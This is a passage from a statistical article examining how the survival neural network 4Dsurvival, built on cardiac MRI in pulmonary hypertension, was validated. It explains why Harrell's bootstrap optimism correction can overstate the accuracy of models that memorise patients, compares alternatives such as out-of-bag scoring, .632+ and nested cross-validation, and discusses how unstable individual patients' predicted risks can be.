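A separate branch predicts survival by multiplying each of the code's 13 numbers by a weight and adding up the results. The sum is the logarithm of the patient's relative risk, so a patient whose sum is 0.7 higher than another's has about twice the predicted risk of dying at any given moment.

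Training minimises a mixture of two losses:

total loss = α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × Cox loss

The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original motion values and the rebuilt ones. All 302 patients contribute to it, whereas the Cox loss has one term for each of the 85 deaths. With α set at 0.6, the network has to learn a code that reflects how hearts move in general as well as who died, which makes it harder to memorise individual outcomes.

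It could still do so, because it has about 1.8 million weights. Bello and colleagues added two further safeguards. At each training pass, the network set a random 71% of the input values to zero and had to rebuild the complete set from the rest. A penalty also pushed the weights towards zero.

### Tuning by particle swarm

Bello and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation to choose the six settings that had to be fixed before training. This method moves several candidate combinations of settings through the allowed ranges, pulling each one towards the best combinations that it and the others have reached so far.

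| Setting | Range searched | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs set to zero | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Units in each hidden layer | 75 to 250 | 78 |
| Length of the code | 5 to 20 | 13 |
| Weight on reconstruction (α) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.00003 | 0.000014 |
| Penalty on weights | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 0.000002 |

The search ran for 50 steps and scored each candidate by six-fold cross-validation. Each held-back group had about 50 patients and 14 deaths, so any single score was noisy. The search settled on nearly the smallest hidden layer allowed and discarded most of the input, as expected with so few patients.

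### The bootstrap as they ran it

For each of the 100 bootstrap samples, Bello and colleagues ran a new swarm search and trained a new network with the settings it found. A bootstrap sample from this cohort contains about 191 different patients and 54 of the 85 deaths, so each refitted network had considerably less to learn from than the original network.

The whole job, including the original search, took 131 hours on a computing cluster with an NVIDIA Titan Xp graphics processor. An output file label in *4DSurvival in PH* suggests 50 evaluations per search. If that means 50 candidate combinations, each search required 300 training runs, plus one for the final network. The original cohort and 100 bootstrap samples would then require 30,401 runs, averaging about 16 seconds each.

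Training was this quick because the network worked on 11,514 motion values, not on the images. A large network trained directly on images could realistically take an hour per run, and the same procedure would then take almost three and a half years. Even for 4Dsurvival, 1,000 bootstrap samples would have taken about 54 days.

Bello and colleagues don't mention keeping all copies of a repeated patient in the same fold of the six-fold cross-validation. If they split the copies across folds, the search would have favoured settings that help the network memorise. The refitted networks may then have overfitted more or less than the original, so the optimism estimate could be too high or too low.

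### What the correction changed

Bello and colleagues applied the same bootstrap to three simpler Cox models. The first used the right ventricle's volume when full and when emptied, and the percentage of blood it pumps out. The second used three measures of strain, which is how much the heart muscle deforms as it contracts. The third combined imaging measurements with age, sex, six-minute walking distance, symptom class and the pressure in the lung arteries.

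| Model | Apparent C-index | Corrected C-index (95% interval) | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4Dsurvival | 0.86 | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) | 0.11 |
| Volume measures | 0.60 | 0.59 (0.53 to 0.65) | 0.01 |
| Strain measures | 0.64 | 0.61 (0.57 to 0.66) | 0.03 |
| Imaging and clinical factors | 0.66 | 0.64 (0.57 to 0.70) | 0.02 |

Before correction, 4Dsurvival led the best simpler model by 0.20. After correction it led by 0.11, so nearly half of its apparent advantage was optimism. The simpler models' results barely changed because those models had little room to overfit. The volume model had three inputs and was fitted to data with 85 deaths, or about 28 per input, and a weighted sum of three numbers can't reproduce the outcomes of 302 individuals. Comparisons of apparent performance will therefore almost always favour a flexible model over a rigid one.

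A model should be judged by its corrected C-index, even if its optimism is high, provided that the correction is large enough for a network that can memorise its training data. The network overfitted the most and still had the highest corrected C-index, while the volume model had almost no optimism but ranked patients only a little better than chance.

The lead over the simpler models was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0012 against volume, 0.016 against strain and 0.006 against the combined model. The paper's abstract gives only the comparison with the volume model, the weakest of the three. Gill and colleagues later described the 0.59 as the result for volume measures and clinical risk factors together, but the model that included clinical factors scored 0.64.

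The MRC London Institute of Medical Sciences was even less precise in its announcement, *AI analysis learns to predict survival from the movement of your heart*, where it wrote that the technology "correctly predicts a patient's prognosis 75% of the time". A C-index of 0.75 describes how well the model ranks pairs of patients, not how often its forecast for one patient is correct.

The correction does not apply to one of the paper's figures. In it, Bello and colleagues plotted the patients' codes in two dimensions and found that patients with similar survival times clustered together. The network had learned the codes from these same patients' survival times, so some clustering would appear even if the network had only memorised those times.

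### No calibration

The paper reports no calibration. Its measures of accuracy are the C-index and a comparison of survival curves for patients above and below the median risk score. The curves differ clearly, but that shows only that the network can separate high-risk from low-risk patients. The supplementary analyses listed in *4DSurvival in PH* cover the number of mesh points, the use of positions instead of movements, and cross-validation as an alternative to the bootstrap, but not calibration.

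The paper also doesn't describe a baseline risk, so a doctor can't use 4Dsurvival's output to tell a patient her chance of being alive in two years. Checking calibration would have taken very little extra work, because the group had already refitted 100 networks and could have measured their calibration slopes along with their C-indexes.

### Three results for one network

The 2018 preprint reported a corrected C-index of 0.73 for the same 302 patients.

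| | Preprint, October 2018 | Published paper, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent C-index | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Corrected C-index (95% interval) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.78) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Bootstrap samples | 50 | 100 |
| Computing time | 76 hours | 131 hours |
| Simpler models for comparison | volume | volume, strain, imaging with clinical factors |

Both versions use the same inputs, network structure and tuning ranges, and Bello and colleagues do not explain the increase. Doubling the number of bootstrap samples can't be the whole reason, because more samples make the optimism estimate steadier but don't affect the apparent C-index, which also rose. The group must have retrained the main network, and a new search with new random starting weights could easily change the apparent C-index by 0.01. The rest of the increase comes from a slightly lower optimism estimate, 0.11 instead of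 0.12.

The comparison with the volume model also seems to have changed. The network's lead grew from 0.14 to 0.16, but the p-value rose from below 0.0001 to 0.0012, which suggests a different statistical test. A 0.02 shift in the C-index is small relative to a 0.09-wide interval, but it shows that the second decimal place depends partly on the run.

Eight months later, the same group reported a bigger jump. In *Joint analysis of clinical risk factors and 4D cardiac motion*, Jin, Savioli and colleagues (2019) gave the original network a C-index of 0.80, above the upper end of the interval in the earlier 2019 paper, which they cite for a description of their patients. They say they used a bootstrap because the sample was small, but not whether they subtracted optimism or repeated the tuning in each sample. Without those details, we can't treat the 0.80 as a better estimate than the 0.75.

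Jin and colleagues mainly asked whether eight clinical factors, such as age and walking distance, would improve the network. The best version, which passed the code and the clinical factors through an extra layer, reached 0.83, a just-significant improvement over the original network (p = 0.04). As a useful control, they replaced the clinical factors with random noise, and that version reached 0.81. About a third of the improvement therefore appeared without any clinical information, and the remaining difference of 0.02 is well within the intervals of both versions.

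### No external test since 2019

Bello and colleagues wrote that the "main limitation of our study is relying on internal validation". They proposed next to train the network on larger and more diverse groups of patients from several centres, with other predictors alongside the images. They would then validate it externally, in a clinical setting, against established risk scores. In 2018 they had already registered a plan for a multicentre study. Declan O'Regan, the senior author, said in the institute's announcement that the team would first evaluate the algorithm on larger cohorts with centres in the UK and Europe.

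No group appears to have published an external test of 4Dsurvival as of December 2026. Two of its developers, O'Regan and Jinming Duan, contributed to the 2023 review by Gill and colleagues, which presents the network as a case study. The only survival result in that case study is the bootstrapped 0.75 from 2019. The review calls external validation "the default approach for all AI studies" and advises against relying on internal validation alone.

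The model has not been tested at another hospital, but it is still available. The group published its code, and *4DSurvival in PH* gives the location of a saved network that can make predictions for new patients. The patients' data are private, but another hospital could test the finished network without them. It would need heart scans from patients with the same form of the disease, several years of follow-up, and the software that turns films into motion values.

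Kramer, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in pulmonary hypertension*, reviewed 53 studies, 44 of them single-centre, and found that researchers had seldom validated deep-learning models externally. The review includes the 2017 study by Dawes and colleagues but not 4Dsurvival. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, still describe most of the research as retrospective and single-centre.

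Other researchers have built new models instead. In *Machine learning cardiac-MRI features predict mortality in newly diagnosed pulmonary arterial hypertension*, Alabed, Uthoff and Zhou (2022) used heart scans from 723 patients in the ASPIRE registry, 516 for training and 207 for validation. Their patients had a different form of pulmonary hypertension, and their method extracts features from the scans without 4Dsurvival's network. Their results support the idea that heart scans can predict survival in this disease, but they don't test the London model.

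## Why the correction can fail for models that memorise patients

Nobody has tested 4Dsurvival externally, so its C-index of 0.75 depends entirely on Harrell's correction. In step 5 of the correction, developers score each refitted model on the original cohort, but about 63% of those patients were in its training data. This overlap hardly affects regression models with enough data, but it can seriously mislead developers of neural networks.

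A model that memorises patients predicts their outcomes almost perfectly in any dataset that includes them. Its score in step 5 therefore stays high, the drop from step 4 to step 5 is small, and the bootstrap underestimates the optimism.

### A network that memorises everything and learns nothing

Suppose a cohort has 200 patients, of whom 100 died within two years and 100 survived. Their scans contain no information about who will die, so any model's AUC on new patients is 0.5. A network memorises the cohort, giving a score of 1 to every patient who died and 0 to every patient who survived, so its apparent AUC is 1.00. Each refitted network memorises its bootstrap sample and also has an AUC of 1.00 on that sample.

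In step 5, the AUC depends on 10,000 pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived. Each patient has a 63.2% chance of being "seen", meaning included in the bootstrap sample. Both patients are seen in 0.632² = 40.0% of pairs, exactly one is seen in 2 × 0.632 × 0.368 = 46.5%, and neither is seen in 0.368² = 13.5%.

The network ranks every pair of seen patients correctly and, by chance, half the pairs of unseen patients. Its accuracy on mixed pairs depends on how it scores the unseen patient. If it gives unseen patients 0 or 1 at random, it averages 75% on mixed pairs. For example, when a seen patient who died (score 1) is paired with an unseen survivor, the survivor scores 0 half the time, which is correct, and 1 half the time, which is a tie and counts as half. If it gives unseen patients random scores between 0 and 1, it ranks every mixed pair correctly, because seen patients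 who died score 1 and seen survivors score 0.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Correct if unseen patients score 0 or 1 | Correct if unseen patients score in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen | 3,996 | 3,996 | 3,996 |
| One seen | 4,651 | 3,488 | 4,651 |
| Neither seen | 1,353 | 677 | 677 |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 8,161 | 9,324 |

The step 5 AUC is therefore 0.82, or 0.93 with in-between scores. Harrell's formula then gives a corrected AUC of 1.00 − (1.00 − 0.82) = 0.82, or 0.93 with in-between scores. The network's true optimism is 0.50, but the bootstrap estimate is only 0.18 or 0.07. Drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't help, because the error is the same in every sample.

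The corrected AUC would also differ little between a network that had learned something useful and one that had not. If unseen patients' scores fall between those of memorised patients with and without the event, the corrected AUC is 0.865 + 0.135 × the AUC among unseen patients. A useless network therefore gets 0.93, and one with a true AUC of 0.80 gets 0.97.

Real networks rarely memorise this completely, since developers penalise complicated solutions and stop training early. At the other extreme, a regression with eight predictors and hundreds of deaths has too few parameters to memorise individual patients, so its prediction for a patient barely depends on whether that patient was in the sample. The best evidence so far on where flexible models fall between these extremes comes from other kinds of data.

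### Random forests and suicide prediction

The largest test used records from seven American health systems. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) predicted suicide in the 90 days after an outpatient mental health visit. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. They built it with more than a hundred predictors on 9,610,318 visits up to September 2014, of which 2,318 preceded a suicide. They then applied the finished model to 3,754,137 visits from 2015 to 2017.

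Harrell's correction, with 500 bootstrap samples, gave an AUC of 0.88. Five-fold cross-validation gave 0.83, and the AUC on the later visits was 0.81.

Patients and clinical practice changed between the two periods. For example, patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, made 4.2% of the earlier visits and 11.0% of the later ones. Cross-validation used only the earlier visits and still gave an AUC 0.05 below the bootstrap's, so these changes can explain at most the remaining 0.02 of the gap.

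In the master's thesis *Comparing Internal Validation Methods for a Random Forest Prediction Model*, Liao (2020) reports an earlier version of the analysis and distinguishes Harrell's correction from a calculation that people often confuse with it. Liao calls this second calculation approximate optimism correction. It averages the refitted models' scores on the original cohort (step 5) and subtracts nothing.

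| Estimate | AUC | Share of suicides that followed the 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in step 5, no subtraction | 0.920 | 32.0% |
| Harrell's correction | 0.911 | 28.7% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.832 | 11.7% |
| Later visits | 0.811 | 15.1% |

The apparent AUC was 0.926, so Harrell's correction removed only 0.015. The last column gives the share of visits followed by suicide that staff would reach if they offered extra help after the 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk. The corrected bootstrap estimate was 29%, but the share on the later visits was 15%.

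Harrell's figure is 0.878 in the published paper and 0.911 in the thesis. One possible reason is that Coley and colleagues resampled people, keeping all of a person's visits together, while Liao's description of the bootstrap mentions only sampling by outcome. If Liao drew single visits, almost every frequent patient would have had some visits in the sample. Developers should not resample single images for the same reason.

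The bootstrap also left out tuning, but that probably made little difference. Liao tried 12 combinations of settings on the full development data, and their cross-validated AUCs ranged only from 0.821 to 0.832. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* also kept its settings fixed and described its optimism estimate as a lower bound. If a model memorises patients, the bootstrap underestimates optimism even when developers repeat every step.

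Liao's forest could not memorise single visits, because the settings with the best cross-validated AUC required at least 100,000 visits in each final group of a tree, which would include about 24 suicides on average. The correction was still far too small, so it can fail even when a model doesn't memorise individual patients.

Coley and colleagues attribute the failure to the 63% overlap, but they did not design the study to separate its effect from those of the rarity of the outcome, the size of the dataset or the number of predictors. They advise caution in similar settings but don't rule out the method for every flexible model.

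Jacobucci and colleagues, in *Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance*, reached a similar conclusion from simulated data and a real example. They found that many of the studies in which machine learning predicted suicide better than ordinary regression had used random forests with Harrell's correction. This pairing gave "highly inflated prediction estimates", and with proper validation the flexible models had no advantage over linear ones. The correction therefore favoured the flexible models, because it removes nearly all of a simple model's optimism but only part of a flexible model's.

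Researchers still use Harrell's subtraction with random forests. In *A predictive model based on maternal immune-inflammatory markers for ARDS identification*, a study of newborns on ventilators, the researchers refitted a random forest with six predictors on 500 bootstrap samples and applied the subtraction. They also held back a separate test set, which gives a performance estimate without the correction's flaw.

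### Simulated gene data with few patients

Image cohorts look more like the data that Dubray-Vautrin, Gravrand and colleagues (2025) simulated in *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model* than like nine million visits. The researchers based their simulation on 76 people with head and neck cancer. Each simulated patient had four clinical variables and activity levels for 15,000 gene transcripts, 200 of which affected the risk of relapse or death. The researchers created 100 datasets at each of five sizes, from 50 to 1,000 patients, and fitted Cox models with three types of penalty against overfitting. They measured the models' true performance on 1,000 further simulated patients.

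The table shows AUCs for predictions three years ahead. The ranges cover the three penalties.

| Method | 100 patients | 500 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| New simulated patients | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Conventional bootstrap | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| .632+ bootstrap | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.52 to 0.53 | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0.61 |
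| Nested cross-validation | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

With 100 patients, the models performed no better than chance, but the conventional bootstrap estimated their performance at 0.82 to 0.88. A model given the exact effect of every gene and clinical variable would have reached only 0.82, so some of these estimates were higher than any model could achieve. The bootstrap estimate also fell as the number of patients grew, even though the models improved.

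Their conventional bootstrap, however, trains on each bootstrap sample, scores on the original dataset and averages those scores, like Liao's approximate version, whereas Harrell's correction subtracts an estimate of optimism from the apparent score. Harrell's correction would usually have given lower figures, but only slightly lower for a model that memorises, because the apparent score and the score on the bootstrap sample are both close to 1 and cancel out. The results for 100 patients also fall within the worked example's range of 0.82 to 0.93, although the models were much less able to memorise than a neural network is.

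The study therefore shows the danger of scoring refitted models on patients from their own training data, but it doesn't measure how wrong Harrell's correction would have been for these models.

### Copies of the same patient in tuning

A second leak can occur within each bootstrap sample, before the optimism calculation. If developers tune the model by cross-validation and split the sample at random, copies of the same patient can end up in both the training folds and the held-out fold.

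When a bootstrap sample of n draws is split into six folds, as in 4Dsurvival, about 57% of held-out draws are of a patient who also appears in the training folds. The training folds contain 5n/6 draws, each with a 1/n chance of being the same patient as a given held-out draw. The chance that none of them is the same patient is (1 − 1/n)^(5n/6), which is close to e^(−5/6), or 43%. With ten folds, the share of held-out draws with a copy in the training folds rises to about 59%.

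The leak favours settings that encourage memorising. If the useless network from the worked example gives unseen patients scores between 0 and 1, it can misrank only pairs in which neither patient has a copy in the training folds, and it ranks half of those correctly by chance. Its tuning score is therefore about 1 − 0.43²/2 = 0.91, so the search would select it over a carefully regularised network that would score 0.75 on new patients.

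The final correction could become larger or smaller. Refitted models with memorising settings score higher on their own bootstrap samples, which raises the optimism estimate, but they also score higher on the patients in the original cohort that they were trained on, which lowers it. In either case, the refitted models no longer come from the same procedure as the original model, whose cohort had no repeated patients.

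Keeping all copies of a patient in the same fold prevents the leak and takes no extra computing time.

### Scoring only the patients who were left out

The simplest remedy for the main flaw is to score each refitted model only on its out-of-bag patients, the roughly 37% not drawn in its bootstrap sample. This requires no additional training because only the scoring changes. The memorising network then scores 0.5, which is correct.

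Developers can calculate the out-of-bag estimate in two ways. They can calculate the C-index among the out-of-bag patients of each bootstrap sample and average the results, or they can average each patient's predictions from the refitted models that didn't train on that patient and then calculate one score for the whole cohort. *Discriminating malignancy of pulmonary nodules*, a study of a blood test for lung nodules, uses the second method. The researchers refitted and retuned their model on 1,000 bootstrap samples from 149 patients. They report the apparent, Harrell-corrected and out-of-bag estimates side by side and treat the out-of-bag estimate as the main one, because it uses only predictions from models that didn't train on the patient being scored.

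With 1,000 bootstrap samples, this version averages about 368 predictions for each patient, all from models fitted without that patient. An average of many models often predicts better than any single one, so the result may slightly overestimate the performance of the one model that doctors will use. Averaging also needs care with networks that use the Cox loss, because their scores are relative, and a score of 2 from one refitted network may not mean the same as a score of 2 from another. Calculating the C-index separately for each sample avoids this problem.

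The main drawback of out-of-bag scoring is that it usually makes the final model look somewhat worse than it is, because the refitted models learn from only 63% as many different patients. According to *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026), the same 63% limits how large a model developers can refit. In large samples, a logistic regression on a bootstrap sample is certain to have a solution only if it has fewer than about 63% of the predictors that the full cohort would allow.

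The names that published papers give their bootstrap methods can be misleading. *Machine learning-assisted prognostic model for mortality in ICU patients* describes "bootstrap optimism correction" but scores each refitted model on its out-of-bag patients. *The Differences Between Individuals Engaging in Nonsuicidal Self-Injury and Suicide Attempt* scores the refitted models on the full original data but calls the results "out of bag". The developers of the suicide model in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* used a variant that tested each bootstrap iteration on a true holdout set. Readers therefore have to check which patients the refitted models were scored on.

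### The .632 and .632+ estimates

The .632 estimate tries to offset the pessimism of out-of-bag scoring by mixing in some of the apparent performance:

.632 estimate = 0.368 × apparent performance + 0.632 × out-of-bag performance

This fails for models that memorise. The useless network gets 0.368 × 1.00 + 0.632 × 0.50 = 0.68.

Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani proposed the .632+ estimate in 1997 to fix this. It gives more weight to the out-of-bag performance when the model overfits more. For the C-index, the calculation has three steps:

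1. Divide the gap between apparent and out-of-bag performance by the gap between apparent performance and 0.5. The result, R, is 0 for a model that doesn't overfit and 1 for a model whose apparent performance is pure overfitting.
2. Calculate the weight w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R).
3. Calculate (1 − w) × apparent performance + w × out-of-bag performance.

For the useless network, R is 1, so w is also 1 and the .632+ estimate is 0.50. For a network with an apparent C-index of 0.95 and an out-of-bag C-index of 0.70, R is 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 and w is 0.79. The .632+ estimate is then 0.75, and the .632 estimate is 0.79.

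*Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer doctors, suggests the .632+ estimate for small samples because the standard bootstrap may still overestimate performance there. Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues call .632+ too pessimistic, especially with 50 to 100 patients. Their AUCs don't support this for the smallest samples, where .632+ gave about 0.50 and the 100-patient models had learned so little that they also scored 0.50 on new patients. The estimate was too low with 1,000 patients, at 0.56 against 0.60.

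The method has also worked for survival data. *Comparison of the Cox Proportional Hazards Model and Random Survival Forest Algorithm* used .632+ to compare a Cox model with a random forest on clinical trial data, where Harrell's correction could have favoured the forest.

### Cross-validation, repeated and nested

Cross-validation also avoids the overlap, because it splits the cohort without duplicating patients. With five folds, for example, developers train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every patient has been scored by a model that didn't train on them. Each model trains on 80% of the patients, compared with about 63% in a bootstrap sample, so the estimate is less pessimistic than the out-of-bag estimate.

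The result of a single split depends partly on chance, so developers often repeat the process with new splits and average the results. Ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation take 50 rounds of training, far fewer than the 500 or 1,000 that are common for the bootstrap. *Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting Overall Survival* tested a neural survival network over 50 folds in 472 people having radiotherapy for cancer that had spread to their bones. The network had a pooled C-index of 0.779, against 0.763 for a standard Cox model, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so a network's lead can be small when the test patients are new to both models.

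Ordinary cross-validation is still too optimistic if developers also use it for tuning. If they try 50 combinations of settings and report the best cross-validated C-index, that score is too high, because the combination scored best partly by suiting those particular folds. Nested cross-validation separates tuning from scoring. Developers choose the settings with a second, inner cross-validation within each set of training folds, and use the outer fold only for scoring.

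The remaining problem is that the five-fold estimate is noisy. In the gene simulations with 100 patients, its standard deviation across datasets was 0.09 to 0.10, so although it was close to the truth on average, a single team could easily have got 0.62 for a useless model. The standard deviation of the .632+ estimate was only 0.03 to 0.04, partly because it pools many refitted models. Splitting the data once into training and test parts was worse, with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.12. In the suicide data, the confidence interval from a single split was 36% wider than the one from cross-validation.

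| Method | AUC for the useless memorising network | Rounds of tuning and training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's correction | 0.82 to 0.93 | 100 to 2,000 | misses most of the optimism if the model memorises |
| Out-of-bag scoring | 0.50 | same as Harrell's | pessimistic, as each model sees 63% of patients |
| .632 | 0.68 | same as Harrell's | still rewards memorising |
| .632+ | 0.50 | same as Harrell's | can be pessimistic in larger cohorts |
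| Nested five-fold cross-validation, ten repeats | 0.50 | 50 | noisy in small cohorts |

Few researchers have run such tests on image networks. The closest study is *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026), which compares ways to tune networks that classify medical images. The researchers measured how far the validation AUC of the winning settings was from the network's later AUC on test images. This gap was smaller with cross-validation than with either of two holdout methods in all 24 comparisons. The advantage shrank as the development sets grew, which supports using cross-validation for cohorts of a few hundred patients.

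That study covers classification, not survival with censored patients, and it doesn't include the bootstrap. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of Harrell's correction with out-of-bag scoring or nested cross-validation on image-based survival networks in general. The size of the error for such networks is therefore unknown, although its cause is clear.

### What this means for 4Dsurvival's 0.75

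Bello and colleagues scored each of their 100 refitted networks on all 302 patients, including the 191 or so it had trained on. The flaw therefore applies to their corrected C-index of 0.75 and is likely to make it too high. The confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.79 doesn't account for this error.

The network did not memorise its patients completely, because its apparent C-index was 0.86 and complete memorisation would have given 1.00. But the gap between its C-index on seen and unseen patients could still be much larger than the reported optimism of 0.11.

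As a rough calculation, suppose each refitted network ranked pairs of seen patients as well as it ranked its own bootstrap sample, and its accuracy on mixed pairs was halfway between its accuracy on seen and unseen pairs. The drop from step 4 to step 5 would then be 46.5% × ½ + 13.5% = 37% of the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen pairs, so a drop of 0.11 would mean a gap of 0.30. If the networks scored about 0.86 on their own samples, their C-index on out-of-bag patients would be about 0.56.

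This figure is probably too low. Each refitted network learned from fewer distinct patients than the final one, and repeated patients raise the score on a bootstrap sample even for a model that generalises well. The same calculation would also give too low a figure for an ordinary regression, where Harrell's correction is known to work. It would lower the C-index of the combined imaging and clinical model from 0.64 to about 0.61. Still, the published numbers are compatible with a true C-index near 0.75 and with one not far above 0.6.

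The comparison with the simpler models is less certain too. Those models had little room to overfit, so their corrected figures of 0.59 to 0.64 are probably close to right. Any optimism remaining in the network's 0.75 would inflate its 0.11 lead over the best of them by the same amount. Jacobucci and colleagues found the same one-sided comparison in suicide research.

The paper's main text doesn't report the figures that would resolve this, which are the refitted networks' scores on their own samples and on out-of-bag patients. The group also trained and validated the network by nested cross-validation, which avoids the overlap. *4DSurvival in PH* lists the program for this, and the paper's supplementary notes compare the two approaches. The main text reports only the bootstrap result, so a reader who relies on the 0.75 should look at that comparison first.

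The group could also calculate an out-of-bag C-index, possibly without retraining any networks. According to *4DSurvival in PH*, the saved output contains predicted scores and a record of which patients each bootstrap sample included. If it has every refitted network's scores for all 302 patients, the calculation would take minutes. Otherwise, the group would have to repeat the 131-hour run and save those scores. Each sample would leave out about 111 patients, about 31 of whom died, so the C-index from any one sample would be noisy, but the average over 100 samples would be much steadier.

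The group could also test the correction on this network by shuffling the outcomes, so that each patient's heart motion is paired with a different patient's follow-up time and survival status, and then repeating the entire procedure. No model can predict shuffled outcomes, so the corrected C-index should average 0.5 over several shuffles. If it averaged 0.65, the correction would be missing about 0.15 of optimism on data with no signal, and the 0.75 would need a similar warning. With 20 bootstrap samples instead of 100, each shuffle would take about 27 hours on the original computer.

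## How much one patient's predicted risk changes when the model is retrained

A patient could get a very different prediction from a network trained on another 302 people, even if 4Dsurvival's C-index of 0.75 were exactly right. Instability is this variation in a patient's predicted risk across models built by the same procedure on different samples or with different random starts. Optimism is the gap between a model's average accuracy on its training data and on new patients, so a model can have little optimism and still be very unstable.

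### Equal C-indexes, different risks

Suppose two invented models predict the two-year risk of death for the same four patients.

| Patient | Outcome | Risk from Model 1 | Risk from Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | died | 70% | 30% |
| Finn | died | 30% | 70% |
| Gita | survived | 40% | 40% |
| Hugo | survived | 10% | 10% |

Each model correctly ranks three of the four pairs that contain one death and one survivor, so both have a C-index of 0.75. Their average predicted risk is also the same, but Eva's risk is 70% with one model and 30% with the other.

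Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, fitted a logistic regression with eight predictors to 500 patients from the GUSTO-I heart attack trial, 35 of whom died. They then refitted it on bootstrap samples and used each new model to predict risk for the original 500. The C-index varied little, with 95% of the values between 0.77 and 0.82, but for a patient whose original predicted risk was 20%, the new predictions ranged from about 0% to 80%. When they used all 40,830 patients in the trial, the range for such a patient was 15% to 25%.

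Changing the type of model can also change a patient's predicted risk. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, applied five methods to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The AUCs ranged only from 0.81 to 0.84, but one patient's predicted risk was 3% with a random forest and 37% with a neural network. Poor calibration of the random forest explains part of that gap.

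### Four levels of instability

Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish four levels at which predictions can vary, from the whole population down to one person. They illustrated these with simulated patients whose average risk was 0.5. One predictor affected the risk, and ten others were noise. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 patients and fitted a logistic regression to each, with a LASSO penalty, which shrinks the effects of weak predictors and drops some entirely. They then applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 new people.

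| Level | Predictions that may vary | Result with 100 patients per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Population average | mean predicted risk of everyone | between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of models |
| 2. Distribution | spread of predicted risks across everyone | shape differed noticeably, and so did calibration |
| 3. Subgroup | mean predicted risk of a group | mostly 0.1 to 0.3 for people with low values of the useful predictor |
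| 4. Individual | predicted risk of one person | 0.14 to 0.85 for a person whose true risk was about 0.5 |

As the cohort grows, the population average and calibration curves stabilize sooner than individual predictions. To estimate an overall risk of 0.5 to within 0.05, developers need 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 385 patients. At that size, the average and the curves had largely stabilized, but individual predictions still varied widely. Even with 5,000 patients per model, estimates for the person with a true risk of 0.5 were off by up to about 0.1.

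### Measuring instability with the bootstrap

Riley and Collins measure instability with the same kind of refitted models as Harrell's correction, so a team that has run the correction needs only three more steps:

1. Save the finished model's predicted risk for every patient in the development cohort.
2. Save each refitted model's predicted risks for the same patients, using at least 200 bootstrap samples.
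3. Compare each patient's predictions from the refitted models with the original one.

One of the two plots Riley and Collins recommend is the prediction instability plot, which shows each patient's original risk on the horizontal axis and all the refitted models' predictions for that patient on the vertical axis. If the model is stable, the points lie close to the diagonal. Lines mark the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the predictions. Riley and Collins avoid calling the range between these lines a "confidence interval" because it describes how much the predictions vary and may not contain the patient's true risk.

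The calibration instability plot shows one calibration curve for each refitted model, all calculated on the original patients. If the curves spread widely, the finished model may be badly calibrated on new patients, even if its own curve looks perfect on the patients it was trained on.

The instability index summarises the variation for one patient as the average distance between the refitted predictions and the original one:

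index for patient i = (1/B) × Σ |risk from refitted model b − risk from the original model|

Suppose the original model gives an invented patient, Ines, a risk of 0.30, and five refitted models give her these risks:

| Refitted model | Ines's risk | Distance from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.134 |

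Ines's index is 0.134, so a refitted model typically changes her predicted risk by about 13 percentage points. The formula uses absolute distances because the increases and decreases nearly cancel, leaving an average refitted prediction of 0.31, almost the same as the original. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 0.25, Ines would be treated under the original model but not under two of the five refitted models. Riley and Collins call this share, 40%, the classification instability index.

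They calculated the average index for several models of death within 30 days in GUSTO-I, all with seven predictors.

| Model | Patients (deaths) | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 (2,851) | 0.003 |
| Logistic regression | 300 (21) | 0.032 |
| Logistic regression with LASSO | 752 (53) | 0.019 |
| Random forest | 752 (53) | 0.044 |
| Random forest, recalibrated on held-back patients | 752 (53) | 0.067 |

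The averages look small partly because only 7% of the patients died, so most predicted risks were low and could not change much. Some patients in the 300-patient cohort had an index as high as 0.17. The 752-patient cohort met the recommended minimum size for seven predictors, but a patient whose original risk from the LASSO model was 0.4 still had a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.6. Holding patients back to recalibrate the random forest made it less stable because it left fewer for training.

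To calculate the index for image networks trained with the Cox loss, developers must estimate a new baseline risk for every refitted network before they compare its predictions.

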